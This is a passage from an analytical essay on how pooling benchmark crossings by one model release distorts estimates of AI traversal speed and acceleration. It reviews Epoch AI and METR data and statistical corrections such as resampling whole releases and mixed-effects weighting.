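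The release schedule also hides real differences between benchmarks. Suppose the developer publishes one model each January. Its 2024 model is the first to pass any of the lower baselines, and it passes all of them. Its 2026 model does the same for the upper baselines. The developer's internal models could have reached a given lower baseline at any time during 2023 and the upper one at any time during 2025, so the actual traversal time could be anywhere from about one year to about three. One field might have taken 14 months and another 33, but both would appear in the public record as exactly two years.

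The twenty results agree perfectly because the dates are so coarse, and this agreement narrows the pooled interval. More frequent releases would make the dates more precise, but adding benchmarks would not, because they would use the same release dates.

Sometimes the recorded time is zero. On the LSAT, for example, GPT-3.5 was below the median applicant and GPT-4 was well inside the top quarter. If no other model had done better in between, AI reached the median and the top quarter on the same day. Zero is not a plausible estimate of how long it takes to cross this part of the human range. It also has no logarithm, which is a problem for analysts who work with logarithms. Dropping such cases removes some of the fastest traversals, while replacing zero with a small number makes the answer depend heavily on the number chosen.

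The older dates are coarse too, but an error in the date for Go affects only one of the four older times.

### New benchmarks start near the frontier

Benchmark designers want tests that distinguish between current models. A speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* recalls that it used to be very easy, perhaps too easy, to make a benchmark on which models started at zero. Designers now have to look harder for tasks that the best models have not mastered, so they tend to choose tasks near the limit of what AI can already do. Models may have passed the lower levels of human performance on these tasks before anyone wrote the test.

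Epoch AI's *Capabilities index* explains that models spend so little time in the middle of a benchmark's range that its scores cannot show long-run trends. A benchmark that runs from the level of a good student to that of an expert covers a smaller range than chess did, because the first chess programs were worse than novices. Models would cross that smaller range in less time even if AI improved at the same speed.

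Suppose each of the twenty benchmarks covers only a quarter of the range from beginner to best human, and AI crosses the whole range at a constant pace. If AI crosses a benchmark's range in two years, it would then take eight years to cross the full range. Using eight years instead of two raises the pooled estimate from 2.9 to 9.1 years, and the estimate that counts the release once from 11.2 to 14.8. Both assumptions could be wrong, but the example shows that counting each release once does not correct for narrow benchmarks, so an analyst also has to check which human levels each test covers.

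The age of a benchmark also limits how long a traversal it can record. If a benchmark appeared in January 2024 and evaluators test only models released since then, the longest completed traversal it can show by January 2026 is two years. A field that needs ten years will still be unfinished, so an average of completed times will leave it out and be too short. Evaluators can reduce this problem by running older models on the benchmark, which can extend the record backwards, and by keeping unfinished fields in the analysis with the time elapsed so far as a minimum.

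Benchmark selection can also make traversal look slower than it is. If AI crossed the human range on some task before anyone thought of making a benchmark for it, that fast traversal is missing from the record. Designers who reject easy tasks may end up with fields in which AI is unusually slow. The narrow ranges and short observation periods still make traversal times look shorter, but the net effect of benchmark selection is uncertain.

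Many crossings can occur close together without providing any traversal times. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* compares AI with people using benchmark questions rated for difficulty on several scales. It reports that in 2023 and 2024, language models overtook good 13- to 14-year-old students, roughly the top fifth of their age group, on every dimension where the comparison was feasible. This shows how broadly the models had improved by then, but a traversal time for any dimension also requires the date when models crossed a different human level on it.

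### Has the process changed?

A defender of the short estimate can argue that chess and Go are no longer relevant, because one training run can now improve performance in many fields. If future progress comes from general models, two years may be a better guide than 17, and including the older times makes the estimate worse.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* provides some evidence that the process has changed recently. It finds faster progress on three metrics, seemingly from the time when reasoning models appeared in 2024. These metrics mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. That makes the tasks well suited to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks with answers that are harder to check, and few benchmarks cover enough model releases to find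 out.

Short traversal times also predate general models. AI crossed the narrow range of human performance on ImageNet in three years, using networks that only classified images.

But suppose the argument is right, and one general level of capability now determines when AI passes each baseline. If the frontier moves along a capability scale at speed v, the traversal time on benchmark j is:

T_j = w_j / v

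Here w_j is the distance between the lower and upper human baselines on that scale. Twenty benchmarks give twenty distances, which together give a good idea of how much the range of human performance differs between tasks. But all twenty benchmarks share the same v, the speed the forecaster wants to know. The more completely general models have replaced separate systems, the less information each extra benchmark adds about speed.

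The argument also requires leaving out the four older times. The remaining twenty have a geometric mean of two years and a standard deviation of zero. The pooling formula would then give an interval from 2.0 to 2.0 years, which would imply that two release dates had determined the speed of the new process with certainty. If the release is the unit, there is only one observation, which is not enough to calculate an interval from the data.

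More releases would improve the estimate. Suppose three further releases give traversal times of 1, 2 and 4 years over comparable human ranges, and all four are independent. The geometric mean is still two years, and the 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 4.9 years. This interval is useful and much narrower than the one that includes chess and Go. Its width reflects how much the new process varies between releases. If the releases share a training method, the interval is still too narrow.

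The pooled interval of 1.9 to 4.2 years has a similar upper limit only by coincidence. About 78% of the variation behind it is the difference between the older times and the new ones, and the rest is variation among the four older times, because the twenty new times are identical. Someone who thinks chess and Go are irrelevant has no reason to use an interval whose width comes entirely from including them.

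The pooled average of 2.9 years is also hard to interpret if there are two processes. It falls between the old process's 17.2 years and the new one's two years, and where it falls depends on how many benchmarks are counted. A forecaster who is unsure which process will apply to a new field can give each a probability and keep the estimates separate. With a 70% chance of the new process and a 30% chance of the old one, the forecast would include many outcomes around two years and a substantial chance of a decade or more. A narrow interval around 2.9 years would hide that uncertainty.

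### Traversal speed in published forecasts

The documentation of several well-known forecasts does not show that any of them uses pooled traversal times, although one uses similar data. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts how AI might automate AI research. One of its parameters is how fast AI improves at research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions and selecting and interpreting experiments.

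To estimate how fast AI's taste would improve, the AI Futures Project examined how fast AI had crossed the human range on various metrics. Its post leaves the list of metrics and their weights to a more detailed page. Nothing in the post shows that the project gave every metric equal weight or counted several crossings by one release separately. The model also measures improvement in taste against effective compute, which combines computing power with the quality of the algorithms. If effective compute had also grown quickly, a fast run of releases would not necessarily count as fast improvement in taste.

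The parameter matters because the project uses it to ask whether better research taste could make AI progress accelerate by itself after full automation of AI research. The answer depends on whether taste improves fast enough to make up for new ideas becoming harder to find. Each doubling of the speed-up to research takes a certain time, and the ratio of one doubling time to the one before it is, in the median case:

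2^((0.315 / 0.248) − 1) = 1.21

Each doubling therefore takes about 20% longer than the last, so progress from taste alone would slow down. If taste improved 27% faster and nothing else changed, 0.248 would rise to 0.315 and each doubling would take as long as the one before. With any faster improvement, each doubling would be shorter than the last, as happens in 38% of the project's simulations. An error of 27% is small compared with the nearly fourfold gap between 11.2 and 2.9 years in the worked example. The two figures have different units, since the example measures speed in years, but a forecast this sensitive needs a careful account of how it weights the historical cases.

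An earlier forecast, *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), relied more on judgement. In it, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long it would take to get from an AI that outperforms the best human coders to one that outperforms the best human AI researchers, with only humans doing the research. They gave a 15% chance that the first such coder would also outperform the best researchers. If it did not, their median estimate was four years, with an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10 years. They based this on separate cases, such as whether the missing skills would need new training environments or a scientific advance. They used the history of game-playing AI as one example of how fast researchers overcome such barriers, not as a sample of traversal times. They later added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

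Other forecasts avoid traversal times. Davidson's report on the speed of AI takeoff instead estimates the gap in effective compute between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does not treat research taste as a separate skill, and its forecast ends before the period in which the AI Futures Model uses its taste estimate to predict further acceleration.

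Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* comes closest to the problem in the worked example. It compares GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 on five exams and converts their percentiles into standard deviations of human performance. GPT-4 improved by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, 1.0 on GRE Quantitative, 1.2 on the LSAT, 1.4 on GRE Verbal and 1.9 on AP Calculus, an average of 1.2. The post estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, or about 1 to 1.5 factors of ten, and concludes that a tenfold increase raises performance by around one standard deviation.

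Treating the five exams as independent would give a 95% interval of 0.6 to 1.8 standard deviations for the average gain. Twenty exams with the same spread would narrow it to 1.0 to 1.4. More exams would not reduce the uncertainty about compute, because every exam compares the same two models. If their compute differs by 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude, an average gain of 1.2 standard deviations amounts to between 0.8 and 1.2 per tenfold increase in compute.

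Redwood Research warns that its estimate has big error bars and checks it against other models. On Codeforces and the mathematics test AIME, each step from OpenAI's o1-preview to o1 and then to o3 was again worth about one standard deviation. A training run of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero suggested two to four standard deviations per tenfold increase. Redwood also notes that AI has historically crossed the human range more slowly than the post's preferred model would probably predict near the top.

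An error in traversal time would carry over into a forecast. Suppose AI takes two years to go from the level of a company's median employee to that of its best researchers, and then makes five years' worth of progress in one year. It would advance by 2.5 times the distance between the median and the best. If the traversal time were 2.9 years, it would advance by 1.7 times that distance, and if it were 11.2 years, by only 0.4 times. Those two times come from the worked example and cover wider ranges, so they cannot simply replace the two years. But an analyst who pooled comparable times in the same way would predict an advance about four times as large as an analyst who counted each release once would.

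## What pooling does to estimates of acceleration

Acceleration is a change in speed, so estimating it requires measuring speed in at least two periods. Counting the human baselines that AI passes each year can give the wrong speed for both periods, and the errors may not cancel. Even if AI is improving at a constant rate, the count can rise because test-makers have recorded more human scores or because several large releases happened to fall in one year.

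### More baselines produce more crossings

If all human baselines lie on one capability scale, the number of crossings in a year depends on how far the best model moves along the scale and on how closely the baselines are spaced there:

crossings per year = capability gained per year × baselines per unit of capability

Suppose the best model gains 15 points a year and there is one human baseline for every two points. AI then passes 7.5 baselines a year. If test-makers record four times as many human scores, there are two baselines per point and the count rises to 30 a year, although AI is improving no faster than before.

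| Situation | Points gained per year | Baselines per point | Crossings per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 15 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| More baselines, same progress | 15 | 2 | 30 |
| Faster progress, same baselines | 30 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Faster progress, few baselines left | 30 | 0.1 | 3 |

An analyst who saw the count rise from 7.5 to 30 and assumed a constant density would conclude that AI was now gaining 60 points a year. In the last row, the same assumption would lead the analyst to underestimate progress, which has doubled while the count has fallen by more than half. Something similar may have happened between GPT-4 and GPT-5.4, which was by far the stronger model but had fewer unpassed baselines within reach.

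If the density of baselines is known, we can correct for it by dividing the growth in crossings by the growth in density. If crossings per year rise by 40% while the density rises by 30%, capability is growing 1.4/1.3, or about 1.08, times as fast as before, an acceleration of about 8%. This correction is difficult because the density has to describe the part of the scale that the best models are crossing at the time. A new test that every recent model already passes adds nothing to this year's count, though running old models on it may add crossings to earlier years.

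Test-makers tend to choose tasks with human baselines just above what current models can do, and those are the baselines models pass next. SuperGLUE, a 2019 set of language tasks, invited others to submit tasks and then left out most of the submissions because BERT, a language model from 2018, already did too well on them. The tasks it kept were more likely to have human scores just above what models could do.

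Pooling these exam results with the older record adds another distortion. AI passed one of the upper human levels listed earlier for chess, Go and the other older domains in the 1990s, one in the 2000s and four in the 2010s. If the only baselines added for the 2020s are the exam medians that GPT-4 passed and GPT-3.5 had not, the series becomes one, one, four and then six to ten, which looks like steady acceleration. Counting each AI system once gives one, one, four and one. The drop at the end is not evidence of a slowdown either, because the list leaves out every other model of the 2020s. The pooled series also mixes levels set by the best players in the world with levels set by the median exam candidate.

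### Crossings arrive in batches

Even with a constant density, yearly counts vary more than they would if crossings were independent. Suppose that developers publish four major releases a year on average, at random times, and that each makes ten crossings. The average is 40 crossings a year. For R releases a year with m crossings each, the standard deviation of the yearly count is:

m√R = 10 × √4 = 20

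If 40 independent systems had made those crossings at random times, the standard deviation would be √40, or about 6.3. Batches of ten make the variance ten times as large, which is the design effect for clusters of that size when ρ is 1.

This much variation can easily look like acceleration. In the example, the second of two years has at least twice as many crossings as the first about 22% of the time, even though the process has not changed. If the crossings were independent, this would happen about 0.2% of the time. A doubling in the list of crossings from one year to the next is therefore weak evidence of a change in the process, unless the list also shows that many releases contributed to it.

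Batches can also hide a real change. Suppose releases double from four a year to eight, and an analyst compares the two years before the change with the two years after it. The expected numbers of crossings are 80 and 160. That difference is about 1.6 standard deviations when crossings come in batches, compared with about 5.2 if they were independent.

Real releases are more regular than this. Developers plan their schedules, and a developer that waits longer usually has a better model, so its next batch is larger and makes up for some of the delay. Both effects make the totals steadier over several years. Unequal batches make the totals vary more. If each release produced ten crossings on average, with a standard deviation of ten, instead of exactly ten, the yearly standard deviation would rise from 20 to about 28.

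### A chart from 2023

A widely used chart of acceleration appeared in Will Henshall's *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* (TIME, August 2023). It plotted AI's scores against human performance, and according to its title, the rate at which AI surpasses humans at new tasks "is increasing". Henshall bases his main argument on growth in computing power and data and on better algorithms, not on this chart.

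The chart's data come from *Plotting Progress in AI* (2023), a post by Kiela, Thrush and colleagues on Contextual AI's company blog. The post updated a six-benchmark figure from *Dynabench* (2021), a paper that argued for tests that change as models improve. According to Kiela and colleagues, scientists and publications had used the older figure as a quick way to show that progress was accelerating. For instance, Potts (2021) showed it in a lecture under the heading "Benchmarks saturate faster than ever".

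Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* contains the updated data, which cover 12 benchmarks and end in 2023. By then, AI systems had crossed the human baseline on seven of them. Kiela and colleagues do not name the system behind each crossing, but leaderboards and announcements from the time identify most of them.

| Benchmark | Task | When AI passed the human score | System |
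|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Recognising handwritten digits | 2010s, exact date uncertain | An image-recognition network |
| ImageNet | Classifying photographs | 2015 | An image-recognition network |
| Switchboard | Transcribing telephone conversations | 2016 or 2017, depending on the human error rate | Microsoft's speech recogniser |
| SQuAD 1.1 | Answering questions about a text | January 2018, for exact answers | Separate systems from Alibaba and Microsoft |
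| SQuAD 2.0 | The same, with some unanswerable questions | March 2019 | A system built on BERT |
| GLUE | Several language tasks | June 2019 | Another system built on BERT |
| SuperGLUE | Harder language tasks | January 2021 | Separate systems from Microsoft and Google |

The other five are HellaSwag (predicting how a scene continues), MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard, HumanEval and the school mathematics test GSM8K. Kiela and colleagues described these newer tests as approaching saturation. They considered HellaSwag "basically solved" and BIG-Bench Hard still some way behind.

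Counting systems instead of crossings hardly changes the total. No system in the table made two of the crossings, so this chart does not count one release more than once. The closest case is the pair of crossings in 2019, when both systems relied on BERT. A later update could count one release several times, because all five remaining benchmarks test general language models, and one strong release could pass several of them at once.

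The dates give little support to the chart's title. Without MNIST, whose human score is only a rough estimate, there were three crossings from 2015 to January 2018 and three in the following three years. Counting the two that relied on BERT as one would leave two in the later period. Six crossings are too few to show that the rate rose or fell.

The time between a benchmark's publication and a model passing its human baseline has shortened. *Dynatask* (2022) puts it at several years for MNIST, Switchboard and ImageNet, and about a year for SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE. The newer benchmarks' lines on the chart are therefore much steeper.

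Kiela and colleagues scale the lines in a way that makes their steepness hard to interpret. They set the human score at 0 and the best model score in the paper that introduced the benchmark at −1, so every line starts the same distance below human level. Suppose people score 90% on two tests, models start at 60% on one and 85% on the other, and AI gains five percentage points a year on both. The first line reaches human level in six years and the second in one. The second would look six times as steep, only because that test's designers published it when models were already close to human level.

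The later part of the chart shows how much steepness depends on the tests. After AI quickly passed GLUE and SuperGLUE, researchers wrote much harder benchmarks. They also began to test models with few or no worked examples, instead of training them on the benchmark's data. Kiela and colleagues note that the newer curves were slightly less steep as a result. If steepness measured the speed of AI progress, these flatter curves would mean that progress slowed somewhat in the years that produced GPT-3 and GPT-4.

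Researchers also published benchmarks more often in later years, with three of the 12 appearing between 1992 and 2009 and the other nine between 2016 and 2022. All nine test language models in some form, so the recent part of the chart mostly follows one field, which has far more baselines than the older fields had.

### One score per model

The main current claims of acceleration use a different kind of data. Researchers give each model one score, take the models that set a new record, and look for a bend in the line of records over time. A model that passes twenty human baselines still provides only one point, and recording more human scores adds none, so these claims avoid both the inflated counts and the density problem.

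Epoch AI applied this method to its Capabilities Index, using 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. Only 17 of them set a record. Epoch compared a single straight line through those records with two lines joined at a break, and tried 5,000 dates for the break. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024. The slope rose from 8.3 points a year before the break to 15.5 after it, a factor of 1.85, which Epoch rounds to a 90% acceleration.

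Two lines will always fit at least as well as one, because they have more parameters to adjust. Epoch therefore compared the fits using AIC and BIC, two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters, and these favoured two lines by factors of 13.5 and 5.7. When Epoch resampled the record-setting models 2,000 times, two lines scored better in about 90% of the samples on AIC and 80% on BIC.

The size and date of the change are much less certain than its existence. Epoch's 90% interval for the ratio of the slopes is 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date is March 2023 to August 2024. Both intervals come from resampling models as if each model were an independent draw. If models from different developers share methods and data, the true uncertainty is larger.

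The earlier slope depends on few releases, because only six of the 17 records came before the break. Three of those six came within eight weeks of one another, in December 2021 and January 2022. The record rose by almost 15 points between the first of the six and GPT-3.5 in March 2022, then by only 8 points over the next two years. Starting with GPT-3.5 would give an earlier speed of about 4 points a year and a larger acceleration. Epoch reports that leaving out pre-2023 models does not substantially change its conclusions. The 11 later records all came from two developers, eight from OpenAI and three from Google DeepMind.

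METR's Time Horizons show a similar but smaller change. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon grows roughly exponentially, so a shorter doubling time counts as acceleration. Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in this series in October 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) summarises its original result as a doubling every seven months since 2019, possibly shortening to four months in 2024. Going from seven months to four would be a 75% acceleration, so the size of the change depends on the method here too.

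### Four metrics, one without a bend

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested for acceleration more broadly, using the Capabilities Index, METR's horizons, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code. For each measure, it fitted eight curves to the early part of the data and measured how well each curve predicted the next six months. It then repeated the test, adding one data point each time.

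On three of the metrics, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast. Other curves that bend upwards also predicted well on each metric, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

Frequent releases can make progress look faster. To check for this, Epoch AI ran its analysis both with one point per record and with daily values taken from straight lines between consecutive records. In the daily version, splitting the same gain into five small releases adds no extra weight. The main conclusions stayed the same.

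WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch suggests that the test's rules may explain this. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated on training for such conditions. But the data include only about a year of models that predate reasoning training, so an acceleration might have gone undetected.

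| Series | Earlier trend | Later trend | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities Index, break in April 2024 | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | 1.85 times as fast |
| Capabilities Index, by type of model | 6 points a year without reasoning training | 14 points a year with it | 2.3 times as fast |
| METR horizons, break in October 2024 | Slower doubling | Faster doubling | 1.4 times as fast |
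| WeirdML V2 | One trend throughout | One trend throughout | None found |

The second row, from a newer analysis by Epoch AI, gives a higher ratio than the first partly because it compares two kinds of model instead of two periods.

### Do the series confirm one another?

The Capabilities Index and METR's horizons draw largely on the same models, so together they are weaker evidence than they would be if they came from separate sets. In the tables that Epoch AI published with its analysis, 26 of METR's 33 models also have a score on the index. If OpenAI had finished o1 six months later, both trend lines would have changed. The overlap is smaller among record-setters, since only GPT-4, o1, o3 and GPT-5 set records in both series, though most of the other record-setters came from the same few developers.

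If the errors in the two trends had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.65, as benchmark scores do after adjusting for date or size, the two series would provide as much evidence as 1.2 to 1.3 independent ones, by the formula for effective sample size. This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured that correlation for the trends themselves. The second series still helps, particularly against mistakes specific to one of them, such as a badly chosen benchmark or a fault in how METR times its tasks.

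Progress at different developers can also speed up for the same reason. Tillman (2026) thinks a general speed-up in AI progress probably came from test-time scaling, which means using more computing power when a model answers a question. Developers have done this mainly through reasoning training. If Tillman is right, both series reflect the same real event. Their agreement would then support the claim that AI progress accelerated in 2024, but it would still provide only one case for estimating how often AI progress accelerates.

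The shared cause could instead be an artefact of measurement. An index is limited to existing benchmarks, and many of those published from 2024 onwards test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. These tests make up much of the upper part of the scale, so a model that improves mainly at reasoning will climb faster there than it would if the scale had the same mix of tests at every level. The newer benchmarks also separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, with slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as those of older benchmarks.

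METR's test also combines two kinds of task. Roughly the easiest quarter are very short software actions, and most of the rest are longer pieces of work. Suppose a model's ability rises by one unit a year, and each unit adds five percentage points to its score on the short tasks but ten on the long ones. The score will rise by five points a year until the model has mastered the short tasks, and by ten points a year afterwards. The chart will bend upward when the model moves from the short tasks to the long ones, even though its ability has grown at a constant rate. In METR's data, progress does speed up at about that point.

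If both instruments switch to a different kind of test at about the level the best models reached in 2024, both will show a bend in that year. Giving each model only one score does not prevent this, because the score itself is distorted.

WeirdML V2 fits this explanation, since it is a single test with no such join and shows no bend. But it also fits Epoch's explanation, that developers had not trained models for its conditions, and it may have too little early data to show a bend. The artefact is therefore a plausible cause of some of the measured acceleration, but there is no good estimate of how much. A test with equally sharp tasks at every level, run on many models from before and after 2024, would help to separate the two explanations.

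Agreement among more benchmarks has the same limits. METR estimated time horizons on nine other benchmarks, using scores that others had published. In science questions, mathematics contests and programming, horizons doubled every two to six months, close to METR's result for its own software tasks. On tests of operating a computer by sight, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

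Many of these trends come from the same general models. The clearest exception is Tesla's self-driving software, which was built separately and whose time horizon doubled only about every 20 months. This one case does not show that specialised systems improve more slowly, because driving differs from answering questions in many ways. But the similar rates in the other trends are less surprising given how many of the same models produced them.

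METR also warns that researchers may tend to create benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon, which would bias the results towards fast growth. Several of the benchmarks had no recorded human times, so METR had to estimate how long their tasks would take people.

### One speed-up or continuing acceleration?

A bend in 2024 does not mean that progress has kept accelerating since. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to METR's newer data, which begin around the time of the bend. In the linear version, ability rises steadily and the time horizon grows exponentially, doubling every 4.3 months. The quadratic and power-law versions let growth speed up further, while the saturating version levels off. All four fitted the existing data about equally well.

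Their forecasts differ much more. The table gives the average predicted dates for 50% time horizons of one month and 125 years of human work.

| Curve | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |

The saturating curve is missing because it almost never reaches the 125-year horizon. The other three curves reach it at dates that differ by more than two and a half years, and the data give little reason to prefer one of them.

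A commenter who works on METR's estimates replied that the data go back to 2019, and that the more sharply bending curves would probably fit the early years badly. When the reanalysis then included the older models, the curves still fitted about equally well, but a single smooth trend did not fit the visible bend well.

The Capabilities Index gives some evidence against continuing acceleration, at least on its own scale. Epoch AI describes the record as rising in a straight line since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still gives the rate as 14 points a year. That pattern looks more like a single increase in speed than continuing acceleration.

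## Estimates that count releases or fit a common scale

A release can dominate an estimate of traversal speed only if the calculation counts each of its crossings separately. The simplest remedies reduce a release's crossings to one number, or check how much the estimate depends on any one release. More complex methods calculate how much weight to give the extra crossings, or place models, benchmarks and groups of people on a common scale of capability.

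### One number per release

An analyst can count each release once by averaging the logarithms of the traversal times within each release and then giving every release the same weight. The earlier example had traversal times of 49, 30, 20 and 3 years for four older systems, and twenty traversal times of two years each for one new release. Counting each release once gave an estimate of 11.2 years, whereas pooling all 24 times gave 2.9 years.

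A release's traversal times will usually differ, so the analyst has to choose how to summarize them. If fifteen of the twenty times were two years and the other five were 15 years, the release's median would still be two years, but its geometric mean would be 3.3 years. Using the geometric mean would raise the overall estimate from 11.2 to 12.4 years, a much smaller effect than counting the release twenty times instead of once. The median is safer if some results may be wrong, for instance because test questions leaked, but it ignores the five slow fields.

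A single number also doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval with each score on its Capabilities Index. OpenAI's o1 scores 142.7 (140.9 to 143.7), and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3). The intervals overlap, so Gemini 2.5 Pro may not have set a record in March 2025. Traversal times need similar intervals, since a time based on two benchmarks is less reliable than one based on twenty.

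Counting each release once assumes that releases are independent and that a release's second crossing adds no information. The second assumption is slightly too strict, but this usually matters little. Assuming independence is a more serious problem, because releases that share a developer or a training method tend to be early or late together. The method also needs more releases than the five in the example, which gave a 95% interval of 1.9 to 66 years.

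### Leaving out one release at a time

An analyst can measure how much one system matters by removing it and recalculating. The table shows the result for each of the five systems in the example.

| System left out | Estimate with each system counted once | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 years | 2.9 years |
| Chess | 7.7 years | 2.5 years |
| Go | 8.8 years | 2.6 years |
| StarCraft | 9.7 years | 2.6 years |
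| ImageNet | 15.6 years | 2.9 years |
| New release, with all its benchmarks | 17.2 years | 17.2 years |

The pooled estimate barely changes until the new release is removed, and then it becomes six times as long. An analyst who left out single benchmarks instead would miss this, because removing one of the release's twenty benchmarks changes the estimate only from 2.86 to 2.91 years.

The jackknife turns these recalculated estimates into a standard error:

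SE = √[ ((n − 1) / n) × Σ(x_i − x̄)² ]

Here x_i is the logarithm of the estimate without system i, x̄ is the average of those logarithms, and n is the number of systems. The pooled estimate has a standard error of about 1.5, eight times the 0.190 obtained by treating all 24 times as independent. The jackknife is only approximate with so few systems of such different sizes, but an eightfold gap is too large for that to explain.

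A small group of results can matter just as much in real data. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of its test suite, the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to about seven. Most other models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. METR traced almost all of the drop to five machine-learning research tasks from RE-Bench, out of roughly 230 tasks in the suite. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are probably genuine. The drop therefore shows how much the 12-hour estimate depended on those tasks, but it doesn't show that the estimate was wrong.

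Leaving out one release at a time doesn't reveal the problem when two releases influence the estimate in the same way. If a second release also had twenty traversal times of two years, the pooled estimate would be 2.4 years, and removing either release would raise it only to 2.9. The analyst would have to remove both to see the problem. If both releases came from the same developer, leaving out one developer at a time would reveal it.

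### Resampling whole releases

The bootstrap, another way to measure uncertainty, draws a new sample from the data at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the estimate, usually thousands of times. The spread of the results indicates how uncertain the estimate is if the analyst draws the right units. Drawing from the 24 individual times would nearly always select many of the new release's benchmarks, so most results would be near 2.9 years. Drawing whole systems instead includes either all twenty of that release's benchmarks or none.

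With five systems, about 33% of the samples would leave out the new release. The geometric means of those samples would average about 17 years, but any sample containing the release would give a pooled estimate of 3.4 years at most, so the results would form two groups.

Resampling does not make up for having few systems. If each system counts once, the bootstrap's standard error gives an interval of roughly 3.6 to 34 years, much narrower than the 1.9 to 66 years from the usual small-sample formula, because samples drawn from the same five systems vary less than new systems would. Resampling whole developers has the same problem, since with three developers, one sample in nine would contain the same developer three times.

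METR uses a related method to estimate the uncertainty in its time horizons. Its tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, and each bootstrap sample draws families, then tasks within them, then a model's attempts at each task. The resulting intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions. METR does this separately for each model, so the intervals mainly reflect uncertainty about which tasks are in the suite. They don't account for the possibility that a shared training method made several models arrive early, which would require resampling groups of models as well.

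METR also reduces the weight of large task families by dividing each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four separate tasks. Under the same rule, the new release in the example would count as 4.5 systems, and the estimate would be 5.5 years. That weight would be right if the release's traversal times had a correlation of about 0.18, well below the usual correlations between benchmark scores. But METR designed the rule for tasks, and leaving it out changes METR's results by less than 10%.

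### A weight between one and twenty

A mixed-effects model can calculate a weight for each release from how much its traversal times have in common:

log T = μ + release effect + benchmark effect

T is the traversal time on one benchmark, and μ is the average log traversal time. The release effect shifts all the traversals that a release completes, while each benchmark effect shifts only the one on its own benchmark. The model treats both effects as random draws from populations of possible releases and possible benchmarks, respectively.

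Suppose release effects have a variance of 0.7 and benchmark effects a variance of 0.3. A single milestone contains one of each, so its variance is 1. The average of twenty times from one release has a variance of 0.7 + 0.3/20, or 0.715, because only the benchmark effects average out. Weighting each average by the inverse of its variance gives the most precise estimate, so the release gets 1/0.715, or 1.4 times the weight of a single milestone. This matches its effective sample size at a correlation of 0.7. The mean logarithm is then:

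(4 × 2.847 + 1.4 × 0.693) / (4 + 1.4) = 2.289

This converts to about 9.9 years. If the analyst estimates the overall variance from the spread among the five systems, the 95% interval runs from about 1.6 to 61 years. The new weight changes the estimate somewhat but hardly reduces the uncertainty.

| Release effect's share of the variance | Weight of the new release | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 2.9 years |
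| 0.3 | 3.0 | 6.9 years |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 8.6 years |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 9.9 years |
| 1 | 1 | 11.2 years |

The share of 0.7 is close to the median correlation of 0.68 that Epoch AI found between benchmarks from different categories. Adjusting for date or size lowers the correlations to between 0.5 and 0.65, which would give an estimate of 8.6 to 9.6 years. However, all of these correlations are between benchmark scores, not traversal times.

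An analyst can't estimate the share from the example's data. Each older system has only one traversal time, so its release effect can't be separated from its benchmark effect. The new release's twenty times are identical, so software would probably estimate the benchmark variance as zero and give the release a weight of one. Estimating the two variances properly requires many releases with several traversal times each.

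The other nineteen benchmarks do help the model estimate the effect of the new release itself. The model assigns 70% of the difference from the average to the release effect when a release has a single milestone, and 98% for the release with twenty benchmarks. We can be fairly confident that this release was fast across many fields, even though it adds little to what we know about releases in general.

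The statistical model cannot show whether the release was fast because it is a general model. An analyst could add a term for the difference between general models and systems built for one task, but with only one general release, the data could not separate that term from the release effect. The statistical model also assumes that one release effect is enough, although every traversal has a release at each end. If different releases had made the lower crossings, the twenty times would be less alike, and the statistical model would need an effect for each of those releases too. If several releases share a developer or a method, their effects are not independent draws, so the statistical model needs a further level for the developer or method.

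### One scale for models and benchmarks

The methods so far all start from traversal times, which depend on where test-makers happened to record human scores. Ho and colleagues avoid this dependence by fitting benchmark scores with a formula that gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale.

The models do not all have to take the same tests. For example, model A might take only an easy test and score 50%, while model B takes only a hard test and also scores 50%. A third model takes both and scores 73% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. If both tests have a slope of 1, the third model is one unit above the easy test's difficulty and one unit below the hard test's. The hard test is therefore two units harder, and B is two units more capable than A.

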